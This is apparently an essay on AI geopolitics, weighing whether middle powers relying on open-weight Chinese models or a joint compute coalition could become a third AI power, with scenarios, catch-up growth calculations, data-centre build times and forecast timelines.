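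Countries that use open-weight models depend even more on future releases. Chinese developers can stop publishing their weights, and Alibaba had kept its two latest Qwen models closed when the essay appeared. The United States also has some control over the supply, because Chinese developers rely on American chips and learn from American models. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. An American rule aimed only at China could leave Germany or Brazil with older models.

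Using Chinese models may also harm a country's relations with the United States. Kazakhstan joined both the American-led Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation this summer. The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat quotes the US State Department as saying that it cannot trust countries as Pax Silica partners while they take part in initiatives that promote a rival vision of superintelligence. That warning was about membership of organisations. Downloading a Chinese model such as Kimi is a much smaller step, but Washington could extend the warning to cover it.

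If the Chinese releases stopped, a coalition could try to replace them. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. One team in South Korea's contest could perform that many in about two and a half months on its thousand government chips. The experiments beforehand would take much more computation, and the team would need engineers as good as those who built Kimi. Still, replacing the open-weight models would be far cheaper than building Leicht's laboratory.

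*Against Comparative Advantage* proposes, roughly, that each country have a state-backed laboratory that improves on the best open models without trying to match the closed ones. The laboratories could later merge. The essay compares critics of such plans to the World Bank, which advised South Korea against steelmaking in 1969 and twelve years later called the Korean company POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. The comparison shows that a country can build an advantage it didn't start with, but it has the same weakness as the comparison with Airbus, because AI models become outdated so quickly.

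### Carnegie's four scenarios

Whether a few months matter depends on how much better the best models are. Winter-Levy and his colleagues at Carnegie call the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". They combine it with the speed of progress to get four scenarios for middle powers. In "Chokepoint World", for example, progress is fast and the gap is large. The names of the other three suggest the combinations shown for them in the table.

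| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Would following be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | slow | small | Yes, for almost everything |
| Transform or Die | fast | small | Yes, if the country can adapt quickly |
| Tiered Access | slow | large | For routine work, but not for defence or advanced research |
| Chokepoint World | fast | large | No |

In Chokepoint World, American laboratories learn to block distillation and protect their methods, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and American models widen their lead over China's. Open Chinese models then fall further behind the frontier, just when Washington has the strongest reasons to restrict American ones. A third stack would still keep hospitals and offices running, but its members' armies and laboratories would face rivals with much better AI.

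Winter-Levy and his co-authors concede that the two variables aren't independent. This matters for a follower because it can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in what its models can do grows. If the leaders gain one unit of ability a month, a country four months behind is four units behind. If their progress speeds up to three units a month, the same four-month lag leaves it twelve units behind.

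### Will the lag grow?

Open models may fall further behind the leading ones. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and developers now hide much of the reasoning that their models produce before an answer, which gives imitators less to learn from. The US government has also made it harder for Chinese firms to rent chips abroad. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open models were three to six months behind, and says that these changes could increase the lag to nine months.

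More restrictions are likely. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that people in Washington said they wanted tighter export controls and stronger measures against distillation to widen the lead over China, but nobody could say how large a lead would be enough.

Developers may also publish the weights of fewer models. Frontier training costs billions, and a model that anyone can download brings in little money. Publishing weights is also risky, because anyone can then remove the safeguards and nobody can monitor every copy. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed partly because it crossed the company's internal safety thresholds. Beijing may also not want to publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos, since China's enemies could download it.

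The leaders could widen the gap by using their best models to speed up their research before anyone else has access to them. According to the interview summary *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht expects the countries that own frontier AI to keep pulling further ahead once it becomes a core economic input.

The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored less than two points below GPT-5 on Epoch's index, less than six months after GPT-5 came out. Epoch estimates that training it took about an eleventh as many operations as training GPT-5, although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Open models are also cheap to run. AISI calculated that one attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

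Methods also spread through published papers, researchers who change jobs and the models themselves. China has a reason to keep publishing its models, because free models win users abroad and undercut American companies. Its premier has made a "vibrant open-source ecosystem" an official objective. The US government also sees strategic value in open models, partly because American ones can compete with China's.

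So far the evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. Raschka's 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is well short of nine months, and PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the same model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. But Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's broader index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. When a leader suddenly jumps ahead, a large gap in ability opens long before the lag in months reflects it.

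I expect open models to stay within a year of the frontier for office work and ordinary programming. The lag seems more likely to grow in cyber operations and other dangerous fields, where governments have the strongest reasons to stop distillation and open release.

### Adoption first

Some writers think middle powers worry too much about the lag, because how a country uses AI matters more than who builds the best model. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) makes this case for Britain and Canada. It accepts that some military uses need the fastest models, but argues that in factories, hospitals and shipping, a model close to the best is good enough if people build it into their daily work. Munga's *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026) says cheap models have already done well in Africa, where developers choose by "affordability,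 access, and agency".

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that much of the economic gain from AI should go to countries other than the United States if they have access to good models, because most of the other things AI needs to be productive are in those countries. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) argues that dominance of the frontier is "essential but insufficient" for the United States, because discoveries made with AI will soon reach its rivals.

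Leicht objects that competition may punish even small differences. High-frequency trading firms spend heavily to save microseconds, and he thinks AI could make other markets more like this one. He also argues that a country's defences need AI as good as its attackers'. The argument about markets is weaker, because most firms don't compete in microseconds and many use today's software badly. They could gain more from a good open model this year than from a slightly better closed one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic rich.

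Supporters of adoption disagree about whose models to use. Forethought recommends American frontier models, partly because AI companies would lose more by cutting off a country that uses them heavily. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) rejects the idea that Europe's industry needs these models and warns that closer integration would leave Europe more captive. Heavy use does make a cutoff more damaging to the supplier, but also to the country that loses access, and it did not prevent the order of June 2026.

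### A pole or a customer

A successful follower would pass part of the independence test, because it could use American models where they were better without relying on them everywhere. But it would still need American permission to replace its chips, and it would depend on someone else to publish the next open-weight model.

A country can be behind the United States and still be an AI power, as China is. But China trains its own models and makes some of its own chips. A country that downloads Kimi gets the same model that Chinese users have, but not the ability to make a better one. It also gains no advantage over other countries, which can download it too.

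The third stack's members would therefore still be customers of the United States or China, but they would be less dependent and better able to refuse a bad offer from either. To become a third AI power, they would have to train competitive models themselves and get enough chips to keep doing so.

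## Whether a third power could arrive in time

The United States and China add compute every month. A country that stopped following them and trained its own models could gain on them only if its compute grew faster than theirs. How much faster depends on how far behind it starts and how many years it has to catch up.

### The catch-up formula

required yearly growth = leader's yearly growth × (target ratio ÷ present ratio)<sup>1/years</sup>

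In the cluster counts from October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had 7.3 percent as much compute as the United States. If that ratio still holds and American compute grows 2.5-fold a year, their compute would have to grow about 4.7-fold a year to reach half the American level in three years. The ratio would have to rise 6.8-fold (0.5 ÷ 0.073) over that period, or about 1.9-fold a year, and multiplying 1.9 by the American growth rate of 2.5 gives about 4.7.

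Parity with China is easier, because China had only 2.9 times as much compute as they had. If China also grows 2.5-fold a year, they would need to grow about 3.6-fold a year.

| Years available | Yearly growth needed for parity with China | Yearly growth needed for half the US level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 6.5-fold |
| 3 | 3.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 6 | 3.0-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 9 | 2.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

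A later deadline lowers the yearly growth rate these countries would need to match China but raises the total growth required. Matching China in three years would take about 46 times the compute they had at the start. Matching it in six would take more than 700 times, because China would have kept building.

The growth rate of 2.5 originally described single machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, about half from using more chips and half from better chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power added worldwide each quarter had also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock of installed chips has grown faster, tripling in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, but if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow to that rate. So 2.5 is a reasonable guess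 for the next few years, if slightly low. If the stock instead keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, its average since 2022, reaching parity with China in three years would require growth of 4.7-fold a year, and reaching half the American level would require 6.3-fold.

China may not keep up with either rate. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If China's compute only doubled each year, the G7 countries could match it in three years by growing theirs 2.9-fold each year. But they would then have about 11 percent of the American level, and would have passed the test partly because China had fallen behind.

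Some companies have grown this quickly. OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But these companies had customers and eager investors, and mostly rented chips that others had already installed. A group of countries would first have to get the data centres built.

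### Power and construction

Putting up a data centre's building usually takes less time than getting electricity to it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie paper from June, estimated how much the same 100-megawatt data centre would be worth in each of ten countries. Its model projects the income from the data centre's chips over twelve years, subtracts costs and taxes, and gives less weight to money that arrives later.

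In the United States, a one-year delay would cost the owner about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the data centre's value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks would cost $338 million. The paper concludes that governments should shorten the wait for power before spending on subsidies. The dollar figures depend on guesses about future chip rents, and a 5 percent rise in income would raise the data centre's value by more than a year's delay would lower it.

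For a challenger, construction times matter more than the dollar figures. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Reaching full capacity takes another year. For most countries, these estimates are judgements based on a few projects, and they exclude the time spent finding land and getting planning permission. The UAE estimate also predates the war with Iran.

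The gap between Germany and the United States is 18 months. If the leader's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it almost quadruples in that time. A data centre that opens 18 months late is therefore about a quarter as large, relative to the leader's compute, as the same data centre would have been if it had opened on time.

Generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines, can save a year or more. In the United States, a data centre takes an estimated 18 months with its own power and 30 if it waits for the grid. But GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold out through 2028. Large transformers, which new power stations and data centres both need, take more than two years on average to arrive in North America.

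Leicht's project would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, enough for at least fifty sites of the size in the Carnegie model. He would build in several countries at once, using renewable power in Scandinavia, Spain and Australia, nuclear power in France, and old industrial sites in Germany. He argues that slow countries can move quickly, noting that Germany built terminals for liquefied gas within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis.

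### Agreements, chips and people

Governments would have to agree on a joint project before they could build much. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and its Chips Act took 19 months. The pandemic recovery fund was quicker: the Commission proposed it in May 2020 and began borrowing for it in June 2021, after every member state had approved. A treaty with outside countries would add further delay. CERN's convention, for example, took effect 15 months after governments signed it.

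Chip deliveries can start within months for a small order like Humain's. But Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that there aren't three million chips on the market, so the project would have to buy out other customers' contracts to get that many.

A coalition would also have to hire quickly. Leicht wants it to recruit mostly former employees of the leading laboratories, because they know unpublished methods. He expects this to work less well over time, as laboratories limit which secrets each employee knows and AI agents do more of the work. A coalition that spent three years on a treaty might still find the right people but learn much less from them.

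Some of these steps can overlap. If governments agreed by the end of 2027 and Leicht is right that it would take two years from launch to produce a frontier model, the coalition would have one at the end of 2029. If the agreement instead took three years, construction took as long as in Germany, and filling the data centres took another year, the main clusters would be complete in mid-2034.

Neither date includes the time needed to build an independent supply of chips. Even Rapidus relies on American machines and software, and replacing those would probably take well over a decade.

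### What six months cost

In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in June 2026, Leicht estimated that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost of his $500 billion project. Six months have now passed, so by his estimate the project would cost at least $600 billion. He also expects fewer chips to be available, American labs to be further ahead and less willing to sell access to their coding agents, and Washington to see the project as a threat sooner.

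His figure fits an independent trend. The Blueprint assumes that the cost of a leading cluster grows 1.9-fold a year, or 38 percent in six months. At that rate, the $275 billion to $300 billion that Leicht allows for chips and data centres would rise by $104 billion to $113 billion in six months.

The Carnegie model gives a much smaller cost of delay, roughly $30 billion a year when scaled up to 5 or 6 gigawatts. The estimates differ because the model covers a data centre of fixed size that earns its money later, whereas Leicht's figure is for matching competitors who have grown in the meantime. A company deciding where to build can use the lower figure, but a coalition trying to become a third AI power should use something closer to Leicht's.

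He also thinks political awareness will always lag behind what the project needs. By the time treasuries agreed to $600 billion, he says, the project might cost $1 trillion. High Variance, another podcast that interviewed him, says middle powers have "low single-digit years rather than decades" to act.

### Forecasts of different things

Forecasters rarely predict when AI will change the balance of power. They predict particular abilities, and their dates differ partly because the abilities do.

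The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI system could do all of a leading AI company's programming, a milestone it calls an automated coder. Its forecasters have put their median dates between about 2028 and the early 2030s. OpenAI aims to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that can carry out large research projects on its own. This is a company's target, so it is better read as an optimistic date than as a median forecast.

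In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050.

These forecasts can all be right. AI could do a laboratory's programming in 2030 and still be worse than good lawyers or doctors in 2045. The earlier milestones probably matter more for a third AI power, because AI that writes software and conducts research could strengthen the leaders long before it can do every office job. A government that plans around 2050 is therefore taking a considerable risk.

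### If it arrives around 2028

A coalition that started today would be too late. Even at the UAE's pace, a data centre announced in December 2026 would open in October 2028. Noetra's site and the first European gigafactory should also open that year, but neither is large enough to change the ranking. The G7 countries would have to more than quadruple their compute each year to match China in two years.

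In this case, middle powers can mainly improve their position as customers. Leicht recommends offering laboratories data centres in return for a promise that the host country will get new models at the same time as the American market. He thinks a country could get such a deal if it could deliver a gigawatt within one to two years, which few can. He would negotiate with companies rather than the US government, which might reopen a deal over an unrelated dispute, as it did when it brought food standards into technology talks with Britain. The companies would then have a reason to lobby Washington on behalf of their hosts.

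The promise would have helped little in June 2026, when Anthropic switched its models off for Americans too. Leicht accepts this and instead presents the deals as protection against foreign firms losing access to a model that American firms keep.

### If it arrives in the mid-2030s

Nine years would leave time for a serious attempt. To match China by the end of 2035, the other G7 countries would have to outgrow it by about 13 percent a year. To reach half the American level by then, they would have to outgrow the United States by about 24 percent a year. A laboratory launched in 2028 could train several generations of models before that date and learn from its mistakes.

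The leaders may also struggle to keep up their pace. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that if past trends continue, the leading machine in mid-2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and use 9 gigawatts. Five more years of this growth would strain even American companies' budgets. If the leaders slowed down, a coalition would need less money each year to gain on them.

A coalition would have to begin almost at once and keep funding the effort through two or three elections in each member country. It could then match China in compute and perhaps in models. Even so, it would probably still need American permission for its chips, so Washington could stop it.

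### If it arrives around 2050

If the challenger had 24 years, it would need to outgrow China by less than 5 percent a year. But the formula is not a useful guide over that long a period. Compute that grew 2.5-fold a year would be more than 3 billion times larger by 2050, so growth has to slow long before then.

This is also the only case that realistically leaves enough time to build an independent chip industry. The Taiwanese company TSMC, founded in 1987, took about thirty years to become the leading maker of the most advanced chips. India could gain the most from a long wait, because its economy may be much bigger by 2050. The obstacles would then be mainly political, since no government can easily commit its successors to decades of spending.

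### Leads that compound

All three cases assume that the leaders' advantage grows only as fast as their compute, but it could grow faster if their AI speeds up AI research. A laboratory with the best coding agents would improve its next model sooner, and that model would give it even better agents. It could also keep the best agents to itself. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing competing ones.

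An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose better software normally triples what every laboratory gets from its chips each year, but the leader's agents double the pace of its software research, so its yearly gain is ninefold. A challenger that could not copy these improvements would have to make up the extra factor of three every year with chips. To reach half the leader's level in three years, it would need to expand its compute about 14-fold a year instead of 4.7-fold.

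Laboratories are using their agents more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at what customers would pay for it, has been doubling about every month. This figure measures how much work the agents do, not how much they speed up research.

The results so far don't look like a self-sustaining process. When Epoch AI gave its own work tasks to six models in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard it expects of an employee. The best open-weight models have also stayed about four months behind the closed ones on Epoch's index this year. If the leaders' advantage were already compounding strongly, that lag should be growing quickly. But laboratories may have more capable models than they have released, and the process could begin with little warning.

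Experiments also need chips, and even a very good automated researcher would have to wait for its experiments to finish. This would slow the leaders, and a challenger with fewer chips even more.

A third power's chances of catching up after a late start depend largely on whether AI methods keep spreading. Germany and the United States industrialised after Britain and both overtook it, because they could buy British machines, hire British engineers and improve on what they learned. A late AI power could learn from the leaders in a similar way, unless they can keep their best systems private and use them to pull away.

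### What would give a challenger more time

An agreement between Washington and Beijing to slow down would help a third power only if it left that power free to grow. If the United States and China cut their growth to 1.5-fold a year, the other G7 countries could match China in three years by growing 2.1-fold a year. But two powers that agreed to slow down for safety would have little reason to let a third grow faster. The 1968 treaty on nuclear weapons recognises as nuclear powers only the states that had tested one before 1967, and an AI treaty could fix the ranking in the same way. Leicht also thinks Washington is very unlikely to agree, because the United States would lose its lead during a pause while China caught up in chipmaking.

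A new technical approach could make some of the leaders' experience obsolete, but they would still have the most chips to run it on. A challenger that discovered the approach first might be months ahead, but this would help it a lot only if it already had the compute to use the approach.

A chip shortage would slow everyone but would not by itself change anyone's share. Europe 2031 says that the supply chain is already working close to its maximum, so more chips for Europe would mean fewer for others. It estimates that an ambitious European strategy would take about nine percentage points from the American share and 1.5 from China's. Together with the 5 percent it otherwise expects Europe to have in 2031, those points would give Europe a larger share than China has now. However, some of those chips would belong to American companies, and Europe would have to use its position in the supply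 chain to get the rest. A war over Taiwan that stopped production would leave the leaders with most of the chips already made.

An electricity shortage in the United States would help a challenger more. American companies earn nothing from chips they can't power, so they would have a strong reason to build data centres in France, Canada or Scandinavia. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect such limits and growing local opposition to data centres to push construction abroad. They want Washington to lead a coalition of democracies that would take advantage of this shift. Host countries could get more compute quickly, but they would gain independence only if they kept some of the power and chips for their own laboratories.
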